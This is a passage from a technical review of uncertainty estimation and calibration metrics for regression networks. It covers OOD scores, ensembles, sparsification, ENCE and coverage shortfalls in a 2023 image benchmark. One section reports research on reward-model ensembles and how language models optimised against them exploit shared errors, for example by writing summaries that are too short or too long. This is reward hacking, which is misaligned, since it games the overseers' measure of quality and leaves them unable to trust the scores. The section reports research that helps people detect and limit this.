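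| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On the street scenes, feature density did worse than guessing, although its network labelled pixels nearly as accurately as the others. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain information about whether a prediction is correct, but also much else that makes them a poor guide. They also varied how strongly four methods regularise the features. Stronger regularisation clearly improved the ranking of errors for only one method, which trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features.

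### Which objections carry over to regression

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't fix OOD detection with classifiers, because training only on familiar data doesn't require a network to learn what makes other data different. Their objections don't all apply equally to regression.

**Indistinguishable features.** Feature collapse can give familiar and OOD inputs the same features, and then no score based on those features can separate them. Li and colleagues measured this by training a linear probe on labelled features, and Yu and colleagues later did the same for crystals. Even with DINOv2, a large image model pretrained on internet-scale data, the probe's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a difficult set of new classes.

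Regression networks also discard information, and the crystal probe typically did no better than chance, but the consequences are milder than for a classifier. A classifier that fails to detect a new class always accepts a wrong answer. If a heart network computes the same features for two images, it predicts the same volume for both, which is a problem only if the true volumes differ.

**Irrelevant features.** Even when some features separate the two groups, a distance also includes the features that don't. Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best exposed a particular OOD dataset, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions requires examples of the OOD data, and they don't transfer to other OOD datasets. The 32 directions that helped with one set of new classes made detection worse for pictures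 of textures and for photographs of plants and animals.

This objection applies fully to regression because it doesn't involve classes. Suppose a heart network has 512 independent, normally distributed features, and unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in only one of them, by four standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance for that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.995. With all 512 features, the AUROC is only about 0.64, because the difference adds an average of 16 to a squared distance that already has a standard deviation of 32.

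A classifier can be unsure of the label of an ordinary picture, for instance because the picture shows two objects that both have a class. Li and colleagues found that scores based on class outputs separated such pictures from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The predicted variance in regression has a similar weakness. It should be large for a blurred image of an ordinary heart, but may be small for a sharp image of a strange one.

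Epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited data, so it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though the number of unfamiliar inputs in the world stays the same. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart. With more training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

In regression, this affects interval length more than ranking. Suppose volume depends linearly on one feature z, with noise of standard deviation σ, and z² averages 1 over n training images. The epistemic variance of a Bayesian linear model is then roughly

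σ²z²/n

With σ = 8 ml and z = 10, which is far outside the training data, the epistemic standard deviation is 8 ml after 100 images and 0.8 ml after 10,000. If the relation is linear everywhere, this decrease is correct, because 10,000 images determine the line precisely. If the relation bends beyond the training range, the interval is too short, and more data from the same range shorten it further. But the variance remains proportional to z², so ranking inputs by variance gives the same order, and a gate that uses this variance would work as well as before.

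A density model estimates p(x), how common an input is in the training data. But the probability that x is OOD also depends on what the OOD data look like, because by Bayes' rule it depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x). Li and colleagues give an example in which training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density model gives −2 and 2 the same OOD score, although OOD data are almost never near −2, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly places the training mean far below zero gives larger values higher OOD scores and has an AUROC of 0.92.

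They found the same conflict with real features. As they made a Gaussian mixture fit the familiar data less well, its OOD detection steadily improved.

Regression has the same problem, but weighted conformal prediction partly remedies it. The method uses a density ratio estimated from a batch of new inputs, so it takes the alternative distribution into account. But even a perfect ratio only describes which distribution an input is likely to come from, not whether the network's interval for that input is any good.

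### A regression score that ignores errors

Franke and colleagues provide a clear example of this separation in regression. They adapted neuron activation coverage, a method that records how each neuron behaves on familiar data and flags inputs that cause unusual behaviour. For a neuron with output z, it computes

ẑ = sigmoid(z · ∂L/∂z)

where L is a "pseudo-loss" that requires no true value. The derivative measures how strongly the neuron influences L. The method builds a histogram of ẑ for each neuron from familiar data, and an input gets a high uncertainty score if many of its ẑ values fall in rarely filled bins.

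For classifiers, L measures how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal. For regression, Franke and colleagues replaced it with the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the mean prediction on familiar data. They reasoned that equal probabilities are also a classifier's average output on suitable data. For a network with one output, this loss is |ŷ − ȳ|/s, where ȳ is the mean prediction and s is a constant. Its derivative is ±(1/s) · ∂ŷ/∂z, so ẑ depends on how much the neuron affects the prediction and on whether the prediction is above or below the mean.

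They compared the score with an ensemble of ten networks and with dropout on ten tabular datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. They created OOD inputs by moving every data point by about four standard deviations. On six of the ten datasets, the new score had the highest correlation with the OOD label. (They had tuned its settings on shifted data of the same kind, so it may do less well on shifts that nobody anticipated.)

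Franke and colleagues then correlated each score with the squared prediction error on ordinary test data. The new score had the lowest correlation on seven of the ten datasets. They consider this a strength because it means the score responds to unfamiliar inputs and not to ordinary errors.

A score that ignores ordinary noise is reasonable if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network's σ can already describe that noise, and keeping the two separate makes it easier to tell why an input is uncertain. A low correlation between the score and the error can also be harmless in itself. If the noise is equally large everywhere, no score can predict which familiar inputs will have large errors.

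The experiment doesn't test whether the score rises with error on unfamiliar inputs, which is what matters for prediction intervals. Moving the inputs by four standard deviations produces data points with no known true values, so there are no errors to compare with the score. The score detects this artificial shift well, but that isn't a reason to use it to set interval lengths.

### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

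Ensemble disagreement might seem safer than a feature distance because it comes from the predictions themselves. But it only captures errors that differ between networks. Write the prediction of network i as

μᵢ(x) = y + b(x) + eᵢ(x)

where b(x) is the error that all the networks share and eᵢ(x) is the network's own. Disagreement depends only on the eᵢ. If five networks predict 69, 70, 70, 70 and 71 ml for a heart of 110 ml, their disagreement is tiny, although they are all about 40 ml too low. This could easily happen if none of them has seen a heart above 70 ml. Adding more networks averages out the individual errors but leaves b(x) unchanged.

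Researchers have studied this closely in reward models, which are regression models that score how much people would like a language model's response. Developers use them to train language models or to select the best of several responses. This creates a distribution shift, because a language model rewarded for high scores starts to produce text unlike the text the reward model learned from.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. On familiar data, all 25 had similar accuracy. For the largest size, accuracy at judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs made different choices more than half the time.

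Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, partly because they shared errors. When one of them picked a response, models from that run overrated it compared with models from other runs. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs were therefore more robust than those whose members differed only in the final training stage, and both were better than single models.

Neither kind eliminated the problem. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The ensemble's members all made similar errors on such outputs, so penalising disagreement couldn't prevent those outputs.

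*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) explains this with a proof about averaging reward models. If a developer tunes a language model optimally to the average of n independently trained reward models, the language model's true performance converges, as n grows, to that of one tuned to the expected output of the reward-training process. The ensemble removes the problem if that expected output is correct, but any bias in it remains no matter how many models the developer adds.

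Unlike with reward models, nobody searches for heart images on which all five networks are wrong in the same way. But the same decomposition applies, and it may help explain why ensemble disagreement rejected heart images with better-than-average coverage in the 2023 benchmark.

### Why gates worked on synthetic images but not on real ones

Gustafsson and colleagues left open why the mixture gate restored coverage on synthetic cells and chairs but barely improved it on real images. The explanations below are hypotheses, and no one appears to have run the experiments that would show which are right.

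Gustafsson and colleagues suggested using better density models. More Gaussians improved coverage on the aerial photographs but not on the heart images. Li and colleagues' mixture experiment also suggests that a better fit to familiar data doesn't ensure better detection of unfamiliar inputs.

How the shifts were constructed may matter more. In Cells-Tails, about half of the test images are entirely familiar, because they come from the same generator as the training images and have cell counts within the training range. The other half differ only in having counts outside that range, so the network must extrapolate. The unfamiliar images are therefore almost exactly the ones with bad predictions. In most of the real datasets, every test image comes from a new place or institution, so the gate has no unaffected half to keep.

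This can't be the whole explanation for the heart images. Suppose half of the test images were familiar hearts with 90% coverage, and the gate accepted 95% of the familiar images and, as in the benchmark, 71% of the shifted ones. The gate would raise coverage on the images it accepted to about 84%, from 82% without a gate. On Cells-Tails, it raised coverage by about 35 points.

Features irrelevant to the prediction may account for some of the rest. Synthetic images vary in only a few ways. Two rendered chair images differ mainly in the angle and the chair model, so the distance between their features may largely reflect the angle. Real heart images also vary with the scanner, the patient's build and the position of the probe. If these differences dominate the distance, the gate will reject images that look unusual but are no harder to measure. This fits the heart results, where the gate rejected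 29% of images and coverage on those images was only slightly below average.

The tissue images need a different explanation, since the gate accepted 91% of them even though coverage was only about 60%. The network's features may have lost the relevant differences, or the relation between image and target may have changed. If annotators at one institution drew looser outlines around the cell nuclei, similar images would have different targets. One group of annotators could test this by relabelling a sample of images from all the institutions.

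### When distance does track error

Distance is a useful guide to error in some fields. For interatomic potentials, the latent-distance grade of Lysogorskiy and colleagues ranked force errors fairly well. A simple inequality helps to explain when to expect this. Let x′ be the training input nearest to x, at distance d in feature space. Suppose the true value changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the prediction by at most K̂. Then

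error(x) ≤ error(x′) + (K + K̂) · d

because moving from x′ to x changes the true value by at most K · d and the prediction by at most K̂ · d. If the error at x′ is 3 ml and both constants are 2 ml per unit, the error is at most 7 ml at distance 1 and at most 23 ml at distance 5.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a distant input, like the 60 ml heart on the brighter scanner, can still have a small error. A nearby input can have a large error only if an assumption fails or the error at x′ was already large. An assumption fails if the features leave out something that affects the true value, if the measurements are noisy, or if the relation between input and target has changed since training.

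These conditions are easier to meet in chemistry than in medicine. The same physical laws determine the energy of every molecule, so the relation can't change as long as chemists compute the reference energies in the same way. There are also no scanners or stains to create irrelevant differences. But neither the inequality nor calibration data from familiar molecules gives K for new kinds of molecules. For molecules containing fluorine, Hu and colleagues' intervals grew with distance but were still far too short.

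Feature density can also help with images. In Bui and Liu's depth-estimation test, an ordinary network and their density-based one had almost the same error on outdoor scenes (0.358 and 0.360). The predicted uncertainty was 0.086 for the ordinary network and 0.136 for theirs, which is closer to the error but still far too low. An ensemble without a density model did about as well, with a predicted uncertainty of 0.132 and an error of 0.344.

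Data from the new setting can make the link between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions more reliable. *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2020) estimated density ratios with a classifier that separates old images from new ones. The ratios were correlated with how often people chose the correct label for an image, a measure of its difficulty. The paper studied classification, not regression, and cautions that its estimates may not match the true ratios.

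A method can also learn from data how much weight to give density. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) does this for 3D object detection. It rescales each predicted variance according to how unusual the density of the object's features is, and fits the strength of this adjustment to errors on a calibration set. If density is unrelated to error in that set, the fit can make the adjustment very small. But it can learn the relation between density and error only for the kinds of objects and conditions in the calibration set, and a new distribution shift may change it.

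## What comparative measures of uncertainty leave out

Much of the evidence on OOD scores and prediction intervals consists of AUROCs and correlations. These comparative measures can rank methods, but they have no known value that a calibrated method should reach. They can also miss very large errors in the length of prediction intervals.

If a heart network's Gaussian predictions are perfectly calibrated, its 90% intervals, μ ± 1.645σ, contain the true volume 90% of the time. If every σ is then halved and the predicted volumes stay the same, the intervals extend only 0.82 original standard deviations to either side. A Gaussian has 59% of its probability in that range, so coverage falls to 59%, the same as the single Gaussian network's coverage on the tissue images in the 2023 benchmark.

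Halving every σ doesn't change their order. If σ is the OOD score, this leaves unchanged its AUROC, its rank correlation with the errors and its sparsification curve (the last two are explained below). In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, Pernot (2023) doubled every uncertainty in a synthetic dataset of 5,000 points. The average variance was then about four times the average squared error, but the sparsification curve did not change.

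### Measures of order

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of the uncertainties matches the order of the absolute errors. Here are made-up values for five patients:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ (ml) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Absolute error (ml) | 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Rank of σ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank of error | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a patient's two ranks and n is the number of patients. The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Halving or squaring every σ does not change the ranks.

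Even a perfect method would not reach a correlation of 1 between σ and the size of the error, because σ describes the spread of possible errors. A patient with a σ of 12 ml can easily have an error of 2 ml by chance. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew errors from Gaussians with known standard deviations, so the uncertainties were correct by construction, and the correlation was still only 0.55. It fell to 0.31 when the largest σ was three times the smallest, a range they consider more realistic for chemical data.

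A given correlation is hard to interpret without a reference value. Rasmussen and colleagues found one group that took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence of a useful proxy for error, and another that took 0.52 as a reason not to trust the order.

A sparsification curve, also called a confidence curve, shows how the average error changes as one removes the most uncertain inputs. For the five patients above, the average error is 7 ml. Removing patient E lowers it to 5.25 ml, and removing D, C and B in turn gives 4.67, 6 and 3 ml. The usual reference is an "oracle" that removes the patients with the largest actual errors first, which gives 7, 5.25, 4, 2.5 and 2 ml.

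The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the average gap between the two curves, divided by the average error of the whole set. Here the average gap is (0 + 0 + 0.67 + 3.5 + 1)/5 ≈ 1.03 ml, so the AUSE is 1.03/7, or about 0.15.

The first curve depends only on the order of the σs, and the oracle doesn't use them at all. Pernot (2022) adds in *Confidence curves for UQ validation* that matching the oracle would require a very implausible error distribution, in which every error is exactly +σ or −σ. An AUSE of 0 is therefore not a sensible target for a model that predicts a standard deviation.

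### Measures that respond to scale

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) does detect the halving. To compute it, one sorts the inputs by σ and splits them into N bins. In each bin b, one compares the root mean variance (RMV, the square root of the average σ²) with the root mean squared error (RMSE):

ENCE = (1/N) · Σ |RMV_b − RMSE_b| / RMV_b

In a calibrated model, the RMV and RMSE agree in each bin apart from chance differences. After the halving, each RMV is about half the RMSE, so the ENCE is about 100%. Definitions of the ENCE vary, however, and *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the squares of the RMV and RMSE, so the same halving would give 300%.

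Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ENCE above 0. Each bin has a limited number of errors, so its RMSE ends up slightly above or below its RMV, and the absolute value in the formula keeps these differences from cancelling. For Gaussian errors, the expected ENCE of a perfect model with M test inputs works out to roughly

√(N / (πM))

With 5,000 inputs and 36 bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an ENCE of about 5%, which agrees with the simulations in Pernot (2023), *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*. The ENCE would be 8% with the same inputs in 100 bins, and 10% with 500 inputs in 15 bins. An ENCE of 5% may therefore come from a perfect model or from one with a small calibration error. Pernot advises comparing ENCE values only when the bins are identical. For badly calibrated models, the number of bins matters much less, and the ENCE is a good estimate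 of the relative error in σ.

The negative log-likelihood, the loss used to train Gaussian networks, also reflects the halving, rising by 0.81 on average whatever the original σ was. However, it combines calibration and accuracy in one number. For example, if model A's errors have a standard deviation of 8 ml and it correctly predicts σ = 8, its average negative log-likelihood is 3.50. If model B's errors have a standard deviation of only 3 ml but it predicts σ = 1.5, its 90% intervals have 59% coverage, yet its average is 3.32, better than the calibrated model's. B may well be the better model once someone has corrected its σ, but the comparison doesn't show that σ needs correcting.

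The negative log-likelihood also depends on the units. Measuring volumes in litres instead of millilitres lowers every value by log 1000, or about 6.9. Rasmussen and colleagues call a single value "basically meaningless" without another to compare it with.

Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, disagrees. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviations σᵢ, the average of (error/σ)² should be 1, so a calibrated model should have a negative log-likelihood of

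½ · (1 + average of log σᵢ² + log 2π)

If a model reports σ = 4 where the true standard deviation is 8, the reference value is 2.81 but the actual negative log-likelihood is about 4.31. The gap of 1.5 shows that the reported σ is too small. Each model has its own reference value because the value depends on the σs that the model reports. It also depends on the errors being normal, and Pernot found that the errors were clearly not normal for seven or eight of nine published chemistry and materials datasets.

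### Average ranks

Some papers rank the methods on each dataset and then average the ranks. This lets them combine results from datasets with different units, but it discards the methods' absolute performance. If three methods have 90%, 85% and 80% coverage on one benchmark and 60%, 55% and 50% on a harder one, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3 both times. With M methods, the ranks on any dataset average (M + 1)/2, so average ranks can't show whether a field as a whole is improving.

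The table compares these measures with coverage, for a Gaussian model whose σ also serves as its OOD score.

| Measure | What it computes | What leaves it unchanged | Value for a calibrated method | Effect of halving every σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for OOD detection | How often an OOD input has a higher σ than a familiar one | Any change that keeps the order of the σs; any change to predictions or true values | None known | None |
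| Spearman correlation | Agreement between the orders of σ and absolute error | Any change that keeps the order of the σs | Depends on how much σ varies | None |
| AUSE | Gap between removal by σ and removal by actual error | Any change that keeps the order of the σs | Depends on how much σ varies and on the error distribution | None |
| ENCE | Relative gap between σ and error within bins | Swapping σs between inputs in the same bin | Above 0; depends on the bins, test set size and error distribution | Rises to about 100% |
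| Negative log-likelihood | How improbable the true values are under the predictions | A loss of calibration offset by a gain in accuracy | Known for given σs if errors are normal | Rises by 0.81 |
| Average rank | Average position among the methods compared | Any change that keeps the order of the methods on each dataset | None | Possibly none, if every method is halved |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | Share of true values inside the intervals | Any change that moves no true value into or out of its interval | 90% | Falls to 59% |

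Coverage also leaves things out. It doesn't measure whether a method ranks the errors correctly, and it can look right overall when it is too high in one group and too low in another. But it has a target value, so we can check whether a method reaches it.

### Pernot's argument about validation

To test whether a model is calibrated, researchers need to know what value a statistic would take for a calibrated model. Pernot argues that because the error–uncertainty correlation and the ENCE have no such value fixed in advance, researchers mostly use them to compare methods or datasets. They favor the method with the best value without establishing whether it is calibrated. As a result, he writes, "calibration is almost never validated", and readers have to judge the numbers for themselves.

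He especially criticizes comparing correlations between datasets, because a higher correlation isn't necessarily better. A dataset where the noise varies a lot allows a higher correlation than one where it varies little, even if the uncertainties are perfect in both. He recommends checking only that the correlation is positive. One can also simulate a reference value for each dataset, but for the correlation and the ENCE the result depends heavily on the assumed error distribution.

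In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024), Pernot adds that calibration on average is a necessary condition that studies too often overlook. It is the easier check, and its reference values are known, so studies can't justify skipping it for lack of a reference. In the halving example, the average of (error/σ)² would be 4 instead of 1, which is enough to reveal the miscalibration.

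Pernot bases the "almost never" on his knowledge of the field, mainly chemistry and materials science, and not on a systematic count of papers. Hu and colleagues, who reported the coverage of their intervals for interatomic potentials, are among the clear exceptions. But Pernot's logical point doesn't depend on the count. If a paper reports only measures of order, multiplying all its uncertainties by the same positive number wouldn't change its results, so the results can't be evidence that the uncertainties are the right size.

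### Testing the measures themselves

*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tests four measures: AUSE, Spearman correlation, negative log-likelihood and calibration error. Calibration error, which Bui and Liu used for depth estimation, should be close to 0 for a calibrated model.

They created four artificial datasets with one input and one output, so that they knew the true distribution of y for every x. The first has constant noise, and the second has noise that varies with x. In the third, each point lies on one of two curves with equal probability. The fourth has a gap in the training data that the test data fill. On each dataset, they trained an ensemble of five Gaussian networks and an energy-based model, which can learn distributions of any shape. The table gives results for the last two datasets. Lower is better for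 both measures.

| Dataset | Source of predictions | AUSE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the training data | True distribution | 0.55 | −1.6 |
| | Ensemble | 0.60 | 36.4 |
| | Energy-based model | 1.39 | 31.2 |
| Two curves | True distribution | 0.52 | −0.8 |
| | Ensemble | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| | Energy-based model | 0.58 | −0.7 |

The dataset with a gap is a real version of the halving example, with unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble's AUSE is almost as good as the true distribution's, so it gives no sign of a problem. But the ensemble's negative log-likelihood is very poor because many true values lie far outside its predicted range.

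On the two-curve data, the ensemble has a much better AUSE than the true distribution. It predicts the midpoint between the curves, so its error is close to the distance from the midpoint to either curve, and it has learned to output that distance as σ. Its σ therefore ranks the points by error almost perfectly. But where the curves are far apart, the ensemble assigns the highest probability density to the midpoint, where there is hardly any data.

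To test stability, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues computed each measure on test sets of 8 to 65,536 points. Calibration error was the most stable, followed by AUSE, negative log-likelihood and Spearman correlation, and all four had stabilized by about 1,000 points. They recommend calibration error because it is the most stable and interpretable of the four. They also advise replacing Spearman correlation with AUSE, but warn that AUSE and negative log-likelihood can be used only to compare models, not to judge how good a model is.

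The reported evidence against Spearman correlation probably contains a calculation error. The reported correlation approaches zero on large test sets, even for the true distribution on the data with varying noise, where it is 0.03. Gaussian errors with those standard deviations should give a correlation of about 0.5. The ensemble's reported correlation on the two-curve data is −0.04, although its near-perfect AUSE should go with a high correlation. Even if these figures are correct, replacing Spearman correlation with AUSE wouldn't solve the problem of scale, because both measures are insensitive to it.

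Their last experiment used a network that estimates depth from pairs of photographs. As they added more noise to the images, the network's average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, yet its AUSE improved from 0.16 to 0.10 and its calibration error from 0.27 to 0.17. The network's estimates of its own errors may really have improved, but neither measure reflects the more than fivefold increase in average error.

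Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, ran a larger comparison on 26 datasets. They recalibrated models with four methods and checked whether each measure improved. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. They warn that researchers could therefore make a method look better by choosing which measure to report.

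They also simulated perfectly calibrated predictions and then damaged them in known ways. In one test they multiplied every σ by 0.9, which lowers the coverage of 90% Gaussian intervals to about 86%. Measures that compare observed coverage with nominal levels almost always detected this, but the negative log-likelihood and similar scores generally didn't. The formulas predict this, since the change raises the ENCE of a large test set to about 11% but adds only about 0.01 to the negative log-likelihood.

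Distorting both the predictions and the σs wrongly improved calibration error and similar measures on about half of the datasets. A measure can therefore be stable, as Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found, and still improve when the predictions and σs get worse. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE and a criterion that has a built-in absolute target and combines interval length with a steep penalty for coverage below the nominal level.

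### Judging regression uncertainty by OOD detection

Researchers still use OOD detection to evaluate uncertainty in regression. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) derives a large family of uncertainty measures for ensembles of Gaussian networks, with measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from each of four proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule, such as the negative log-likelihood, is a score whose expected value is best when the prediction equals the true distribution.

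For the OOD test, they arranged four handwritten digits in a square and trained ensembles of ten small networks to output the four-digit number. They made eight sets of unfamiliar images. In four sets, they replaced all the digits with photographs of objects, house numbers, clothing or a mixture of these. In the other four, they replaced only one digit, with a character from a different handwriting collection.

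Most of the epistemic measures had an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 over the eight sets, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for the aleatoric measures and 0.71 to 0.80 for the measures of total uncertainty. A replaced thousands digit, the first of the number, was the easiest to detect, and detection got worse towards the last digit. Fishkov and colleagues conclude that epistemic measures are generally the most suitable for this task.

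That reasonably answers which measure detects these images best, but it doesn't show whether the ensemble's intervals have the right length on familiar or unfamiliar images. Nobody could check this for most of the unfamiliar sets, because images such as four photographs of clothing have no correct four-digit number.

Their other two tests, selective prediction and active learning, are also comparative. In selective prediction, only the order of the scores matters. In active learning, a model's uncertainty guides the choice of inputs to label next. For this test they report average ranks over six tabular datasets, with 12.6 for the best measure and 20.5 for choosing inputs at random. The ranks show that the best measure usually beat random choice, but not by how much. The size of the difference has to be read from their separate plots of the negative log-likelihood. Proper scoring rules are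 designed to reward calibrated predictions, but the OOD and selective prediction tests use them only as a source of formulas for ranking inputs.

### When order is enough

Many decisions need only the order of the uncertainties. If a cardiologist has time to review 50 of 1,000 images, she should receive the 50 with the highest uncertainty, and halving every σ would not change which 50 those are. The same is true of a laboratory that can measure only 50 more molecules and picks the most uncertain ones. Pernot's 2022 paper describes a steadily falling sparsification curve as essential for active learning and for detecting unreliable predictions.

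Insensitivity to scale can be an advantage. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* reports Spearman correlation to show how informative the uncertainties are and the ENCE to show whether their size is right. Combining the two into one number would make it harder to tell whether a poor score came from uninformative uncertainties or from uncertainties of the wrong size.

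Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful order either. A model that gives every heart the same σ can have perfect average coverage, but its σ can't help choose 50 images. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* found a milder case in practice, where networks that output a mean and a variance had well-calibrated uncertainties according to the ENCE but did poorly on measures of how well uncertainty carries over to unfamiliar molecules.

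Choosing cases to review depends on ranking them by error. Spearman correlation and AUSE directly measure how well uncertainty scores do this, whereas the AUROC for OOD detection ignores errors. The AUROC is therefore the hardest of the three to defend as a measure of regression uncertainty, unless the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs.

The defence also applies to fewer decisions than it might seem. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose 90% interval is longer than 30 ml. A patient with σ = 10 ml has an interval of 33 ml and is referred, but halving σ shortens the interval to 16 ml, and the patient is no longer referred.

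The scale of the scores can matter even in active learning. Fishkov and colleagues turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax and draw inputs at random using those probabilities, because the inputs with the highest scores may be very similar. Two inputs with scores of 1 and 2 would have probabilities of 27% and 73%, but if both scores were ten times as large, the second input would be drawn almost every time.

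The size of σ also affects searches that combine a predicted value with its uncertainty. Suppose a chemist wants the molecule with the highest value of some property and tests whichever has the largest μ + σ. Molecule A has μ = 70 and σ = 4, and molecule B has μ = 66 and σ = 10, so the sums are 74 and 76 and the chemist tests B. If every σ were halved, the sums would be 72 and 71, and the chemist would test A instead.

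## What rankings show when all methods fall short

Coverage has a target value, but researchers can also use it only to rank methods. A ranking leaves out more when the methods share more of their shortfall from that target.

Suppose three methods for measuring hearts have 80%, 76% and 72% coverage at a new hospital, with a nominal level of 90%. Their shortfalls are 10, 14 and 18 percentage points. The shortfall of method m can be written as

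sₘ = c + dₘ

where c is the average shortfall of all the methods compared, and dₘ is the difference between method m and that average. Here c is 14, and the three values of d are −4, 0 and 4. When one method's shortfall is subtracted from another's, c cancels out, so the ranking depends only on the d values. If better training data lowered every shortfall by 10 points, the best method would be calibrated and the ranking would stay the same. It would also stay the same if every shortfall rose by 30 points.

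An overestimate of error that all the models share doesn't change their order, so it does less harm to a comparison of the models than to an estimate of the error itself. *V-ECE* (2026) compared ways of estimating the calibration error of classifiers, including two that tend to overestimate it. When used to rank eight models, these two had correlations of 0.73 and 0.72 with the true order, while a rival estimator had 0.62.

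### Why methods fall short together

The methods in a benchmark usually learn from the same training data. If those data contain no heart above 70 ml, no method has evidence about larger hearts. A change in how people measure the target also affects every method, because they all learned the old convention.

Methods ranked against each other usually share a calibration set. Lawal and colleagues give an example with jet engine data, in which each engine contributes many readings. They calibrated four conformal methods first on whole engines that were absent from training, and then on randomly chosen readings, most of which came from engines in the training data. The random readings made the calibration errors too small, and coverage on new engines fell for all four methods, from 95–96% to 90–94%, against a nominal level of 95%.

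All conformal methods without weights also rely on exchangeability, so a distribution shift removes the guarantee from all of them together. And the calibration step itself makes methods more alike. It gives every method about 90% coverage on familiar data, whether its predictions are good or bad. What happens afterwards depends on how fast errors grow compared with interval lengths. If errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, and a shift multiplies their size by r and the interval lengths by w, coverage becomes

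P(|Z| ≤ 1.645 · w/r)

where Z is a standard normal variable. Take one network with a typical error of 8 ml and another with 4 ml, both calibrated. If the shift doubles both errors and leaves the intervals alone, both networks end up with 59% coverage. The second network is twice as accurate, but its shortfall is the same.

### The 2023 benchmark read both ways

The 2023 benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues reports coverage for ten methods on six real image datasets, so readers can rank the methods or compare each method's coverage with the 90% target.

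Judged only by rankings, the results look like a success for OOD scores. Adding the mixture-density gate raised coverage on all six datasets for both the single Gaussian network and the Gaussian ensemble. For the single network, it also beat the predicted-variance gate on all six.

The gains are small relative to the target. The gate reduced the single network's average shortfall from 14.4 to 12.2 points, and the ensemble's from 11.4 to 10.5. To get this improvement, the two gated methods had to leave about a sixth of the inputs unanswered.

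The next table gives the shortfalls in percentage points, calculated from the published averages.

| Dataset | Average of ten methods | Smallest shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetWealth | 4.5 | 2.7 (plain ensemble) | 7.6 (quantile regression) |
| VentricularVolume | 16.6 | 10.2 (Gaussian ensemble, mixture gate) | 29.7 (conformal prediction) |
| BrainTumourPixels | 2.1 | 0.9 (Gaussian network, nearest-neighbour gate) | 3.2 (Gaussian ensemble) |
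| SkinLesionPixels | 11.3 | 7.3 (Gaussian ensemble, mixture gate) | 19.2 (conformal prediction) |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 26.2 | 5.9 (conformal prediction) | 35.1 (Gaussian ensemble) |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 14.9 | 5.3 (Gaussian ensemble, mixture gate) | 26.2 (conformal prediction) |

Averaged over the six datasets, the plain ensemble, whose networks have no Gaussian outputs, comes closest to 90%. It falls short by 10.2 points, so its 90% intervals miss about 20% of the true values, twice as many as they should. The Gaussian ensemble with the mixture gate is next, with a shortfall of 10.5 points, and the single Gaussian network is last at 14.4. The average shortfall over all ten methods, c, is 12.6 points, so the values of d range only from −2.4 to 1.8.

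Which of the top two methods ranks first is also close to random. They differ by 0.3 points. Judging by the spreads that Gustafsson and colleagues report, repeating the experiment with other networks would typically move the plain ensemble's six-dataset average by about 0.5 points and the gated ensemble's by about 1.3.

The choice of datasets matters even more. On the tissue images, the plain ensemble covered 81% of the true values, while every method built on Gaussian networks covered between 55% and 61%. Without that dataset, the plain ensemble drops from first place to sixth, and the gated ensemble leads with a shortfall of 5.7 points. The gated ensemble also leads when ranks are averaged instead of distances, or when the six synthetic datasets are included. At least two methods can therefore defensibly be called the best, but all sixty average coverages on the real datasets are below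 90%.

If a user picked the best of the ten methods for each dataset with hindsight, coverage would still fall short by an average of 5.4 points, and the intervals would miss about 1.5 times as often as they should. Using a ranking to choose among these methods could not give a better result.

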